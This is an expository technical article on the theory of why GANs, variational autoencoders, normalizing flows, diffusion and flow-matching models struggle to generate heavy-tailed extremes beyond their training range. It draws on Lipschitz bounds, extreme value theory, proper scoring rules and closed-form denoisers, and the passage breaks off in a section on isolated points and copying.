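# Extrapolation beyond the training range in generative models of heavy-tailed data

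## What does it mean to generate beyond the training range?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a sample of data and produces new data of the same kind, such as images, daily share returns or rainfall maps. Its builders usually want the output to follow the probability distribution behind the sample, including the rare large values. For floods, insurance claims and market losses, these rare values matter most, because one event can cost more than decades of ordinary ones. An insurer simulating the next century of claims needs the model to generate some claims larger than any in its training sample, at about the right rate and of about the right size.

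People usually describe large values as quantiles. A random draw falls below the quantile at level p with probability p, so one draw in a hundred exceeds the 99% quantile. Users often need quantiles far outside their data. For example, with 100 observations a year, the one-in-100-year event is the 99.99% quantile of the individual observations (Johnston, 2025, *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*). Allouche, Girard and Gobet (2026) motivate their work in *Simulation of extreme values with Generative Adversarial Networks* by noting that all n values in a sample fall below the p quantile with probability p^n. With 200 observations, all of them fall below the 99.99% quantile 98% of the time. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) defines extrapolation as starting where n(1 − p), the expected number of observations above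 the quantile, drops below one.

### Heavy tails

A tail is heavy when the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as a power of x, P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α), which is slower than any exponential. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many papers use its inverse, the shape parameter ξ = 1/α. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, where P(X > x) is exactly (u/x)^α for every x above a minimum u. Doubling x then divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, no matter how large x already is.

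The table compares this with two other distributions, a Gaussian centred on zero and a lognormal (the logarithm of the variable is a standard Gaussian). The levels are multiples of each distribution's 99% quantile, so all four columns start from a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the level.

| Multiple of the 99% quantile | Gaussian | Lognormal | Pareto, α = 4 | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
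| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻³¹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | practically zero | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

Values far beyond the training range are practically impossible under the Gaussian but only unusual under the other distributions. The lognormal is harder to classify. Its probability of exceeding ten times the 99% quantile is still slightly higher than that of the Pareto with α = 4, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from a sample of a few thousand values. At a hundred times the quantile, the Pareto probability is about 50 times larger. Some writers call the lognormal heavy-tailed because its tail, like the Pareto's, declines more slowly than any exponential. But it declines faster than any power, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) classifies it as light-tailed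 (ξ = 0).

The tail index also determines which averages exist. For a positive variable, the mean of X^k is the integral of k·x^(k−1)·P(X > x). With a Pareto tail the integrand behaves like x^(k−1−α), and the integral is finite only if k is smaller than α. The mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or below. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Kurtosis requires a finite fourth moment, and so an α above 4. Some real data are near this boundary. For the Amsterdam and Paris stock indices, Allouche and colleagues plot the top one per cent of log-returns on logarithmic scales and get slopes of 0.256 and 0.251. The slope estimates ξ, so α is close to 4. The sample kurtosis of such a series may never converge, however long the series grows.

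### Generators as maps from noise to data

Modern generators are trained in different ways but produce data in a similar way. A function G turns random input noise Z, usually Gaussian or uniform, into a data point.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns a noise vector z into a candidate data point. The discriminator D takes a data point x and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) summarises the standard form, which uses the average of log D(x) over real data plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise. Training adjusts D to raise this sum and G to lower it. Afterwards the user discards D and feeds fresh noise to G to generate data.

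A variational autoencoder also has two networks, but they are trained together on a shared objective. An encoder maps each data point to a narrow distribution over noise vectors, usually a Gaussian, and a decoder maps noise vectors back to data. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from a standard Gaussian. The model generates new data by drawing a vector from that standard Gaussian and decoding it, sometimes adding more noise at the output.

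Normalizing flows build G out of invertible steps, so the user can run G backwards to find the noise vector that corresponds to any data point. The data point's probability density is the density of that noise vector times a factor (a Jacobian determinant) for how much the map stretches or squeezes space there. Training maximises the density the model assigns to the training data.

A diffusion model gradually turns data into noise. Step t multiplies the data point by √(1 − β_t) and adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t, and the steps repeat until almost only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise at each step, and generation runs the process in reverse from pure noise, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps according to Gu and colleagues. Flow matching replaces the random steps with a smooth path. The network learns a velocity for every position and time, and a sample follows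 that velocity from a noise vector at time 0 to a data point at time 1. In the most common version, the training target is the straight-line displacement from a random noise vector to a random data point.

Once trained, each of these models is a function G that turns random numbers Z into data. For a diffusion model with random steps, Z includes the noise from every step. Allouche and colleagues cite a theorem that such a function exists for almost any noise distribution and data distribution, so some G turns Gaussian noise into Pareto data. The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network can represent that G or that training would find it.

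### Range, support and new combinations

The training range is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. It can be narrower than the distribution's support, which is the set of values that can occur. For example, *The Theory of Exceedances* (Rich, 1968), a report for NASA, lists the highest wind speed at Cape Kennedy in each year from 1950 to 1966, and the values run from 39 to 62 knots. An annual maximum of 70 knots lies outside that range, but launch pad designers would still consider it possible.

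A heavy-tailed distribution has no upper endpoint, so every value above the training maximum lies within the support. By contrast, relative humidity as a hygrometer reports it stops at about 100%, and a generator that produces values beyond that is wrong. Engelke and colleagues treat points far beyond the training range as further draws from the distribution that produced the training data, so extrapolation in this sense is different from a change of distribution. Such draws are improbable in any one sample but bound to occur in the long run.

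With several variables, a generated sample can also be new because it combines values that never occurred together in the training data. Suppose the data contain winds up to 62 knots and storm surges up to 3 metres, but no day on which both came near their maximum. A generated day with 60 knots and 2.9 metres is within both ranges, yet the combination is new and may well be worse than any day on record. A generator can produce many such days without exceeding any training maximum, so anyone demonstrating that its output contains "unseen extremes" needs to specify whether these are new combinations or values beyond the training range.

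In high dimensions, new points can routinely fall outside the training range in at least one variable, so doing so is little evidence that a point is extreme in any way that matters. For example, with 100 independent variables and 200 training points, a new point from the true distribution exceeds the training maximum of at least one variable with probability 1 − (200/201)^100, or about 39%.

### How many new values should exceed the old maximum?

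For a single variable, the probability that a new value falls outside the training range is a benchmark that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If n training values and one new value are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the n + 1 values are interchangeable and ties have probability zero, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value therefore exceeds the training maximum with probability 1/(n+1). It is equally likely to fall below the training minimum, so it lands outside the training range with probability 2/(n+1).

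Now draw m new values. None of them exceeds the training maximum exactly when the largest of all n + m values is a training value, and the same symmetry gives that a probability of n/(n+m). The argument extends to the whole distribution of the count. At least k new values exceed the training maximum when the top k of the pooled values are all new, which has probability

m/(n+m) × (m−1)/(n+m−1) × … × (m−k+1)/(n+m−k+1).

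In 1950, Gumbel and von Schelling published the general law for the number of new values above any chosen rank in the old sample. Bairamov and Khan (2007), in *On Exceedances of Record and Order Statistics*, call it the classical result and extend it to distributions with jumps. Rounded data have such jumps, and ties at the maximum push the chance of a strict exceedance below 1/(n+1). Dependence is a more serious problem, because if the training values cluster in time, or the climate that produces them is drifting, the symmetry fails and the benchmark no longer holds.

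With 200 training values and 10,000 new draws, the expected number of draws above the training maximum is 10,000/201, or about 50. The median is about 35, well below the mean, and the chance that no draw exceeds the maximum is 200/10,200, or about 2%.

That last figure is as large as it is because the new draws are all compared with the same training maximum, so whether one exceeds it is not independent of whether the others do. If the draws were independent, each with a 1/201 chance of exceeding the maximum, the probability that none of 10,000 did so would be (200/201)^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻²². In some training samples the maximum is unusually far out in the tail and almost no new draws exceed it, while in others it is modest and new draws exceed it often.

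The true probability of exceeding the sample maximum is therefore random. It follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, whatever the shape of the underlying distribution (Holcombe, 2025, *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*). For n = 200, its mean is about 0.5%, but it ranges from 0.026% to 1.5% across the middle 90% of training samples, a factor of almost 60. By Rich's formula for the variance, the count in the example has a standard deviation of 50, as large as its mean, compared with about 7 if the probability were fixed at 1/201. The count falls between 2 and 150 about 90% of the time.

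This makes a single count poor evidence about a generator. A perfect generator, sampling from the true distribution, would give ten or fewer exceedances for about one training sample in five, and 120 or more for about one in eleven. Drawing more from the same model does not help, because with 100,000 draws the mean and standard deviation both rise to about 500. Repeating the whole exercise, including training, on many independent samples does help. Over 100 samples, the average count should be within about 10 of 50. Counting exceedances of a lower-ranked training value also reduces the relative spread. About 500 of the 10,000 draws should exceed the tenth-largest training value, with a standard deviation of about 155, so the relative spread falls from 100% to 31%. However, most of the draws counted this way fall inside the training range.

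The waiting time for a new maximum is just as variable. In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations* (1959), Wilks found that the number of further draws needed to exceed the largest of n has an infinite mean. For n = 200, the probability of a new maximum is 50% after 200 further draws and reaches 95% only after 3,800.

The benchmark extends to several variables if one first reduces each data point to a single number, such as total loss across a portfolio. A new point's total exceeds all n training totals with probability 1/(n+1). This can happen even when no individual loss is the largest of its kind, so the benchmark also counts new combinations of losses. Holcombe warns that one must choose the summary before looking at the data, since choosing it afterwards can change the probabilities.

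### A correct count with the wrong sizes

As Rich points out for the Cape Kennedy winds, the table of probabilities depends only on the two sample sizes, not on the values themselves. The chance that four more years bring no wind above the 62-knot record is 17/21, or 81%, and it would be the same for any other record from 17 years. For 63 knots, Rich can say only that the chance of staying below that speed is at least 81%, and the method gives the same bound for 90 knots.

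A generator that only replayed its training data would produce no exceedances and fail this test. If it also returned a value slightly above the training maximum once in 201 draws, its average count would be exactly right, even though its tail would be worthless.

Even when the number of values above the training maximum is the same, how large they should be depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. Suppose a new draw from the true distribution has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the training maximum, and a generator produces the expected 50 exceedances in 10,000 draws. If the data are Gaussian, the largest of the 50 should typically be about 1.5 times the training maximum. For a Pareto tail, it should be about 2.9 times the maximum with α = 4, 8.5 times with α = 2, and 73 times with α = 1.

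Choosing among those numbers requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Engelke and colleagues observe that regions without data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs an additional assumption. They take theirs from extreme value theory. Above a high threshold, the excesses of most common distributions approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, and moderately large observations are enough to fit it.

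## Can a network fed Gaussian or uniform noise produce a heavy tail?

Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pareto GAN* that the input noise and activation functions of a standard GAN determine the shape of its output's tail, regardless of the training data. With Gaussian or uniform noise and ordinary layers, the tail never follows a power law.

### Why the output cannot outgrow a straight line

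The proof depends on ordinary networks having a bounded slope. A function G is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives tanh(x) and any straight line as examples. The exponential function is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit.

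If you feed the output of one Lipschitz function into another, the combined function is also Lipschitz, and its constant is at most the product of the two constants. A feed-forward network alternates matrix multiplications with simple activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of these operations is Lipschitz, so the whole network is too, provided it has finitely many layers and finite weights. The constant L can still be large. For ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the upper bound on L is 3^10 = 59,049, although the true constant may be much smaller.

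Comparing the output at a noise vector z with the output at zero gives

|G(z)| ≤ |G(0)| + L‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. So the output grows at most linearly with the noise. Wiese, Knobloch and Korn (2019), in *Copula & Marginal Flows*, derived the first tail bounds for generative networks from this inequality.

If z is uniform noise with d entries between 0 and 1, its length is at most √d, so |G(z)| never exceeds |G(0)| + L√d and can't have a heavy tail. Huster and colleagues add that a tanh or sigmoid layer inside the network also bounds the output, whatever the noise, because the later layers receive only that layer's bounded output.

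They also trained a GAN with uniform noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have α = 1. The generator matched the two peaks fairly well, but every sample they drew lay between −15 and 15. For comparison, a standard Cauchy variable falls outside that interval about 4% of the time.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so large outputs are possible, but they are too rare. With a single noise variable Z, |G(Z)| can exceed x only if |Z| exceeds (x − |G(0)|)/L, and the probability of that is a rescaled Gaussian tail. With d noise variables, ‖Z‖ is at most |Z₁| + … + |Z_d|, and this sum can exceed a level s only if at least one of its terms exceeds s/d. Adding up the d chances gives

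P(|G(Z)| > x) ≤ d · P(|Z₁| > (x − |G(0)|)/(dL)).

The right-hand side falls roughly like exp(−x²/(2d²L²)), while a power-law tail falls like x^(−α). For any L, d and α, the power law is larger once x is large enough, and its ratio to the right-hand side grows without limit as x increases.

Wiese and colleagues reach the same conclusion through moments. A Lipschitz network's output grows at most linearly with its input, so if the noise has a finite k-th moment, the output does too. Gaussian noise has finite moments of every order, whereas a power-law tail has infinite moments of order α and above, so no Lipschitz network can turn Gaussian noise into a power-law tail. Such a network cannot even turn Gaussian noise into a Laplace distribution, whose tail falls like exp(−x).

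### Sharper versions of the result

The bound above gets weaker as d grows, and practical generators often use dozens of noise variables. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, remove this dependence with a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For any single output of the network,

P(|G(Z) − E G(Z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)),

and d does not appear. Adding noise variables therefore does nothing for the tail unless it also raises L. Tam and Dunson prove a similar bound for log-concave noise, meaning noise whose density has a concave logarithm. This family includes the exponential distribution and the uniform distribution on a cube. Here the bound falls like exp(−t/C) for some constant C, so the output can have an exponential tail but not a heavier one.

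These are upper bounds, but two papers derive the shape of the tail itself. A ReLU network divides the space of noise vectors into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight line outwards through that space eventually enters one region and stays there. Huster and colleagues use this to show that the far tail of the output, if unbounded, is Gaussian in shape.

In *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Oriol and Miot (2021) prove more generally that if the output of a Lipschitz map has a tail that converges to one of the limiting shapes of extreme value theory, its shape parameter ξ is zero or negative. Their proof compares how far draws overshoot a high level t with t itself. For a Pareto variable with α = 2, draws above t average 2t, an overshoot of t, however large t is. For a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, the typical overshoot becomes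 negligible relative to t as t grows.

### A worked example

With one noise variable it is possible to write down the map that a perfect generator would need. Let Z be standard normal, let Φ(z) be the probability that Z is at most z, and let the target be a Pareto variable with α = 2 and minimum 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−2). The map has to send each z to the value that the target exceeds with the same probability, 1 − Φ(z). That gives

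T(z) = (1 − Φ(z))^(−1/2).

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) gives the slope of such a map at z as the density of the noise at z divided by the density of the target at T(z). At z = 3 these densities are 0.00443 and 0.0000992, so the slope is about 45. At z = 5 it is about 4,840. For large z the map grows roughly like exp(z²/4), or exp(z²/(2α)) for a general tail index α.

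Suppose a network has learned T perfectly up to z = 3, about where the largest of 740 observations falls, and continues beyond it in a straight line with its slope at z = 3.

| z | P(Z > z) | Exact map | Straight line | Pareto probability of exceeding the straight-line value | Factor by which the network falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 27 | 27 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 178 | 72 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
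| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,868 | 117 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 250 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 31,800 | 161 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 39,000 |

The network produces values above 27 at exactly the right rate, but it produces values above 117 about 250 times too rarely. The true distribution exceeds 1,000 once in a million draws, while the network exceeds it only when z reaches nearly 25, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁵.

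A straight-line continuation is a realistic assumption, because every ReLU network becomes linear far enough out. Neural spline flows, a kind of normalizing flow, are designed to be linear outside a fixed interval. Jaini and colleagues tested another normalizing flow, Real-NVP, on a target with an estimated ξ of 0.81. The trained flow's output had an estimated ξ of 0.15, the same as the input noise, so training had not made the tail heavier. They also proved that, in any number of dimensions, a smooth invertible map from a light-tailed to a heavy-tailed distribution must have an unbounded slope in at least one output.

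### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model applies its network many times, but its output is still a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise. Each sampling step only rescales the current vector, subtracts a multiple of the network's output and adds fresh Gaussian noise. Tam and Dunson join the starting vector and the noise from every step into one long Gaussian vector. Each step is then a Lipschitz function of that vector, so the whole chain of T steps has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_T. This bound does not depend on the length of the vector, which can have millions of entries.

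The bound does depend on the product of the steps' constants, which can be very large. A thousand steps with a constant of 1.01 each give a product of about 21,000. Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* that the bound need not loosen this way if no step moves two inputs further apart. As partial evidence, they report that vectors became shorter at every step in 10,240 sampling runs of a model trained on ImageNet pictures. Shorter vectors do not prove that the distances between them shrink, and pixel values are bounded, so a model of heavy-tailed data may behave differently.

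For flow matching, suppose the learned velocity v(x, t) is Lipschitz in x with constant K at every time. The distance between two samples then grows at a rate of at most K times the current distance, so after one unit of time it has grown by a factor of at most e^K. This follows from Grönwall's lemma, which *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) describes as the standard way to bound such flows. The bound still holds when a computer approximates the flow in N small steps, because each step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + K/N and the product of these constants is below e^K. The map from noise to data is therefore Lipschitz, and the output has a Gaussian-type tail.

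According to *Mirror Flow Matching with Heavy-Tailed Priors for Generative Modeling on Convex Domains* (2025), when the noise is Gaussian and the data are heavy-tailed, the velocity the network is supposed to learn can grow like exp(x²) at some times near the start. This velocity has no Lipschitz constant, so a Lipschitz network can match it only over a limited range.

Diffusion models also start generation from pure Gaussian noise, which doesn't match the noisiest data they see in training. Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* that heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of added Gaussian noise. Even the noisiest training data therefore contain occasional huge values that pure Gaussian noise practically never produces.

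### Layers that are not Lipschitz

The theorem does not cover some common layers. Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention, the central operation in transformers, is not Lipschitz. Self-attention replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all of them, and the weights depend on the vectors. When the vectors are widely spread, a small change in one can shift the weights abruptly, and the slope of the output has no upper limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bounds on the slope grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

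Self-attention does not help a network produce a heavy tail. It outputs a weighted average of vectors, which is never larger than the largest of them, so its output still grows at most linearly with its input. The proof by Wiese and colleagues relies only on linear growth, not on a slope that is bounded everywhere, so its conclusion also holds for networks that combine self-attention with Lipschitz layers.

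Layers that multiply their inputs together can grow faster than linearly. In *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022) prove that no polynomial of finite degree can turn a Gaussian or exponential tail into a power law. For example, the cube of a standard normal variable exceeds x when the variable exceeds x^(1/3), and the probability of this falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/3)/2). That decay is much slower than a Gaussian tail's but still faster than any power law's.

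Exponentials are an exception. Real-NVP multiplies some variables by exp(λ), where λ is the output of a network, and Liang and colleagues list a bounded λ among the conditions that make the flow Lipschitz. If λ can grow linearly with a Gaussian variable, one such layer gives a lognormal-type tail, which still has ξ = 0. A second layer whose λ depends on the output of the first can produce a tail heavier than any power law. A flow without the bound can therefore fall outside the theorem, but nothing in its design favours the right α. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) deliberately applies an exponential as a fixed final step outside the learned network.

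Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, drop the Lipschitz assumption and ask what any map from Gaussian noise to heavy-tailed data must look like. Their starting point is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality,

Var G(Z) ≤ E‖∇G(Z)‖²,

where ∇G is the gradient of G, its vector of slopes. The variance of the output cannot exceed the average squared slope. A standard Student-t variable with 2.1 degrees of freedom (α = 2.1) has a variance of 21, so the root-mean-square slope of any map that produces it is at least 4.6. For α of 2 or less the variance is infinite, and the average squared slope has to be infinite as well. Similar inequalities for higher moments extend the argument to lighter power-law tails.

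A network can still produce a heavy tail if its slopes are large enough, but large slopes amplify numerical errors in invertible models, so a flow that steep may be unstable. When Tam and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on a Student-t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, it severely underestimated the tail.

### What the theorem leaves open

These limits all concern the tail as it extends to infinity, but in practice a generator only needs to be accurate over a finite range. Over any such range, a network with a large enough L can follow the exact map as closely as one likes. In the Pareto example, a slope of 4,840 is enough to follow the map up to z = 5. With that L, Tam and Dunson's bound falls below the true Pareto tail only above about 32,000, which the Pareto variable exceeds once in a billion draws. The theorem itself therefore doesn't prevent a network from reproducing the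 one-in-a-million value, which is 1,000.

For the same reason, it is compatible with the well-known results that neural networks can approximate any distribution. Liang and colleagues explain that those results hold only in the limit of infinitely large models. Similarly, mixtures of Gaussians can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, including a heavy-tailed one, yet every finite mixture has a Gaussian tail.

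Tam and Dunson stress that more training data do not remove the limit. A larger network does not remove it either. More data can move the point where the straight line begins. In the example, raising the sample from 740 observations to 3.5 million would move the end of the learned part of the map from z = 3 to z = 5, where the value is 1,868 instead of 27, but the tail beyond that point would still be Gaussian.

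In Tam and Dunson's experiments, generators failed to produce extreme values that the theorem allows. Tam and Dunson trained several GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but contained no outlying values. They also tried a variational autoencoder, but its training never converged. The furthest of 10,000 points from this distribution typically lies some 14,000 units from the centre. By their inequality, a generator needs an L of only about 3,000 to produce one value of that size in 10,000 draws, and a finite network can have a slope that steep.

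They found a milder version of the same failure in a GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of the S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices from 2008 to 2024. The GAN reproduced the correlation between the two indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones. The real returns cover a finite range, which a steep enough Lipschitz network could have matched, so the theorem alone cannot explain the shortfall, and at least part of it must come from training.

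## Why does training on few samples cut the tail short?

A network that could express a heavy tail may still not learn one, because the usual training losses barely change when the tail is missing. Suppose a model matches a distribution perfectly except that it never produces values in the top 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 contains none of these values with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In those samples, every value is one the model could have produced. With more data, the same problem occurs further into the tail, since about 37% of samples of 10,000 contain nothing from the top 0.01%.

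The truncated distribution even fits such a sample better than the true one. It spreads the missing 0.1% of probability over the remaining values, which raises its density there by a factor of 1/0.999. Over 1,000 points, that makes the likelihood of the data 2.7 times as high.

The other 63% of samples contain at least one value above the cut, and a single such value gives the truncated distribution a likelihood of zero. But a tail can be much too thin without being cut off entirely. Suppose the data follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and minimum 1, whose 99.9% quantile is 31.6. A model matches it exactly up to that point but continues with α = 4. The true one-in-a-million value is 1,000, and the model's is 178. Yet with 1,000 observations the expected difference in log-likelihood is only 0.31, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

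A GAN gets its training signal from the discriminator instead. If half of the inputs are real and half come from the truncated distribution, the best possible discriminator classifies only 50.05% of them correctly. It can reliably identify an input as real only if the value is above the cut, which is true of 0.1% of the real data. Networks also train on small batches, and 88% of batches with 128 real values contain none above the cut.

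### No loss singles out the tail index

Another common loss, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), integrates the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value over all levels. For the Pareto distribution above, the true forecast has an expected score of 0.66667. Removing the top 0.1% raises it to 0.66671.

The CRPS and the negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule scores a forecast distribution against an observed value, with lower scores for better forecasts. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that a forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score under any proper rule, as long as the expected scores are finite.

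The proof uses a forecast that mixes the true distribution G with a heavier-tailed distribution F, giving F weight λ and G weight 1 − λ. However small λ is, F dominates the mixture far enough out, so the forecast has the wrong tail. But its expected score exceeds the best possible score by at most Cλ/(1 − λ), where C is the extra score from forecasting G when F is true, so the difference approaches zero as λ does.

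The forecast's tail is too heavy in this construction, but similar algebra applies when the tail is too light. If the truth is the mixture and the forecast is G alone, leaving out F raises the expected score by at most λC. For a heavy-tailed component with a share of 0.1%, that is at most a thousandth of the increase from forecasting G if all the data came from F. The bound is useless when C is infinite, as it is for the log-likelihood of a Gaussian forecast when the data have infinite variance. Even then, the average loss over a finite training set is finite.

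Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no loss has an expected value that is always lowest at the correct shape parameter ξ, in the way that expected squared error is always lowest at the mean. Suppose most of the data come from a distribution with ξ = 0.25 and a small share from one with ξ = 0.5. The heavier component determines the far tail, so the correct value is 0.5 however small its share. But the expected loss is an average over all the data, so as the heavier share shrinks, it approaches the expected loss for the lighter component alone, which is lower at 0.25 than at 0.5. Once the heavier share is small enough, the expected loss for the whole mixture is also lower at 0.25, the wrong value.

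People often need a high quantile rather than ξ itself. A suitable loss does identify any given quantile, so the difficulty is getting enough data. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

### Gradients dominated by single observations

Heavy tails also make the training signal noisy. Each training step computes the gradient of the average loss over a batch (its slopes with respect to the network's weights) and moves the weights slightly downhill. For example, a network with a single weight w might estimate a clean value x₀ from a noisy version x as wx. The slope of the squared error is then 2(wx − x₀)x, which is roughly 2(w − 1)x₀² for large x₀. Unless w is 1, the gradient has a finite mean only if α is above 2 and a finite variance only if α is above 4.

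For α = 3, the error in a batch's average gradient shrinks with the cube root of the batch size instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many observations instead of four. For α = 1, the mean gradient is infinite, and the sum of the squared values in a large batch is on average only about twice its largest term. One observation then supplies about half of the update, and the size of the update varies enormously from batch to batch. This may be why Tam and Dunson's variational autoencoder never converged on Cauchy data.

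Gradient clipping, a common remedy for unstable training, shortens any gradient above a set length. This also limits the influence of the largest observations, which carry most of the information about the tail. Deleting outliers before training also helps stability, but it removes their influence entirely.

Engelke and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantees behind flexible machine learning methods typically assume bounded data or tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. These guarantees therefore usually don't apply to heavy-tailed data.

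### The best denoiser for a finite sample

For a diffusion model, one can write down the exact function that minimises the training loss, and its output never leaves the training range. Let the training values be x₁, …, x_n, and let x be one of them plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The network's task of predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean value behind x. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of all clean values that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is. In a finite training set there are only n candidates, and Bayes' rule gives

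D(x) = w₁(x)·x₁ + … + w_n(x)·x_n, with w_i(x) proportional to exp(−(x − x_i)²/(2σ²)).

The weights are positive and add up to one, so D(x) lies between the smallest and largest training values for every x. Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023) give the general form of this formula in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* and trace it to a 1961 paper.

Suppose the training values are 10, 12 and 40, and the noisy value is 30. With σ = 20, the denoiser's estimate is 22.9. With σ = 5, it is 39.6, because 40 has 88 times the weight of 12. If the noisy value is 100 and σ = 5, the estimate is 40. A denoiser based on a Pareto distribution with α = 2, instead of on the three training values, would give about 99.

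The sampler uses D(x) to lower the noise in steps. In the deterministic version, a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ gives

x′ = (σ′/σ)·x + (1 − σ′/σ)·D(x).

The last step has σ′ = 0 and returns D(x), so the output lies within the training range even if the starting noise was far outside it. If the steps are small, nearly all the weight has moved to one training value by then, and the output is a copy of that value.

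When the data have several variables, D(x) is a weighted average of whole data points. The limit then applies to each variable and to any sum of them, so the generated total loss across a portfolio cannot exceed the largest total in the training data.

The same reasoning applies to flow matching, where the best velocity points towards a weighted average of training points. In a variational autoencoder trained with squared error, the best decoder output for a given noise vector is also an average of training points, although noise added afterwards can move the result a little further. A GAN's loss on a finite sample is lowest when the generator reproduces that sample.

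*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the diffusion loss has only this one minimiser, and that any network close enough to it will also reproduce training data. The network can therefore generate new data only if it fails to reach the optimum.

### Smoothing fills the gaps between points

Trained diffusion models do produce new data, and the usual explanation is that networks learn a smoothed version of the ideal solution. Theoretical work describes that solution through the score, the slope of the log-density of the noisy data, which for a finite sample equals (D(x) − x)/σ². At low noise levels the score changes abruptly. In the example with 10, 12 and 40, a noisy value just below 26 moves towards 12 and one just above it moves towards 40. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization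 in Diffusion Models*, argue that networks blur these abrupt changes, so that several nearby training points influence the result instead of one.

Scarvelis and colleagues built this smoothing into a sampler that needs no network. They average D over M randomly shifted copies of x. When x is near 26, some copies are closest to 12 and others to 40, and the average falls in between. They prove that as the steps become smaller, every output approaches the average of M training points, possibly with repeats. In one dimension, an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so this kind of smoothing creates new values without extending the range. Averages between distant extremes are also rare, because groups of widely separated points get little weight.

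Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out the output distribution for two training points, −1 and 1. Small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learned a score made up almost entirely of straight lines. Chen proves that, under a formula that closely matches these learned scores, some of the output lands exactly on −1 or 1, the rest spreads over the interval between them, and none falls outside. The proof extends to any number of evenly spaced points.

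Beyond the largest training value M, the score at low noise is almost the straight line (M − x)/σ². Averaging a straight line over a symmetric neighbourhood leaves it unchanged, so smoothing the score there does not weaken the pull back towards M or push values outwards.

A real network can make other errors, and some may carry an output past the training maximum M. For example, if the network pulls samples back too weakly above M and the sampler stops at a small positive noise level, some outputs will end up slightly above M. But the training loss contains almost no information about what the network should do above M, so the size of the overshoot depends on the network and the sampler and has no necessary relation to the tail index of the data.

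### Isolated points and copying

The largest values in a heavy-tailed sample are the most isolated. In a sample of 1,000 from a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the largest value is typically about 38 and the second largest about 24, while neighbouring values near the median are about 0.0014 apart.

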